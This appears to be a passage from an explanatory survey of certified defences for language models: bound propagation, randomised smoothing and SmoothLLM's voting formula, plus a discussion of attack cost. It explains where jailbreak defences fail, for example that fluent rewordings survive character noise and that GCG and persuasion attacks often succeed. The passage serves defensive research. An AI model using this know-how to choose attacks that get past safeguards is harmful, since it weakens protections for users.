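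Recent work has extended the method to longer texts, but still in small models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies models that read text in order and keep a fixed-size summary of what they have read. For some of these models, one certificate can cover a document preceded by any number of copies of an altered passage. On one task, a simple design kept most of its certificates and more than 80% of its accuracy on clean text. Mamba, a more complex design, fell below 78% accuracy in two of three training runs.

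### Certificates from majority votes

Randomised smoothing can certify larger models because it doesn't track the values inside them. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a limited change to the input can't reverse it.

For images, the random alteration is usually a little noise added to every pixel. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for words, because no word is a slightly shifted version of another, and proposes hiding randomly chosen tokens instead.

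For a simple version of such a proof, suppose a filter labels a 100-token message by majority vote over copies that each show only 20 random tokens. If a spammer replaces two tokens, the chance that a copy shows neither of them is (80 × 79)/(100 × 99), or about 64%, so the spammer can affect at most about 36% of the votes. If more than 86% of the copies of the original message lead to the correct label, the majority will still be correct after any two replacements. In practice the filter estimates that share from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

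If the spammer replaces four tokens, about 60% of the copies show at least one of them, and even a unanimous vote is no longer enough for a proof. The filter could hide more tokens, but then it would have less text to judge from. Other forms of smoothing have a similar trade-off. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that the earlier method SAFER reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. The paper's own smoothing method certified 76% of IMDB reviews and 91% of Yelp reviews, but only against word substitutions.

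SmoothLLM applies the same principle to jailbreaks by randomly changing characters in copies of a prompt. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence blocks an attack when it takes a vote over N copies:

sum over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t).

Here α is the probability that the attack fails on a single altered copy. With ten copies, the defence blocks the attack 99.4% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 37% of the time if α is 0.4. The vote therefore helps a great deal against attacks that usually fail when a few characters change, but does worse than a single altered copy against attacks that usually still work.

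To turn this formula into a certificate, SmoothLLM's developers assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this is rarely true. In tests with GCG and PAIR, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε and uses data to estimate the attack's behaviour. The resulting certificate is more realistic but depends on measurements of known attacks, and a new attack might survive more changes.

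*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general, including those for models whose weights are secret. Such a guarantee still depends on how well an attack works after the defence alters the prompt. A jailbreak made by rewriting a request in fluent language can survive typos for the same reason an ordinary message does.

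A more basic obstacle prevents proofs of robustness to free rewording. A proof needs a precise description of every permitted change, such as a list of synonyms or a maximum number of replaced tokens. Nobody has such a description of all the texts that make the same request, and a rewording can change every token. For a chatbot, researchers would also need an exact definition of a harmful answer. If they used a judge model instead, the proof would cover only what the judge flags.

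### Is a breakable defence still useful?

A defence that attackers can break may still be useful if breaking it takes more effort. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Franco's results for fixed disguises also suggest that someone who copies a well-known trick will usually fail against a recent model.

Some attacks need many queries. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG typically makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce one 20-token ending. Companies can also make repeated attempts harder than they are in the laboratory. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

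For many attacks, however, the extra effort is small. In Franco's tree searches, about half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first of the three steps. The persuasion attack on Fable 5.1 used a single rewording and worked almost as often as the full search. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a group of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Good encryption also relies on attacks being difficult, but breaking it would take more computation than any existing technology can provide.

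The protection provided by a higher attack cost depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If each attempt costs one cent and half of them succeed, a success costs two cents on average. Cutting the success rate to 5% raises that cost to 20 cents. This would stop a spammer who earns five cents from each delivered advertisement, but not a thief who expects to find a bank password in someone's inbox. Because Howe and colleagues found that attack costs rise more slowly than defence costs, deterring the thief through more adversarial training could be very expensive.

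The argument that a defence makes attacks too expensive is weakest when an attacker can reuse a successful attack. Having to spend $100 to find a malicious email that works is a serious obstacle if it works on only one inbox, but if the same email works on 10,000, the cost is one cent per victim. A developer who makes this argument should therefore measure both how much a successful attack costs to find and how many times it works before the defence adapts.
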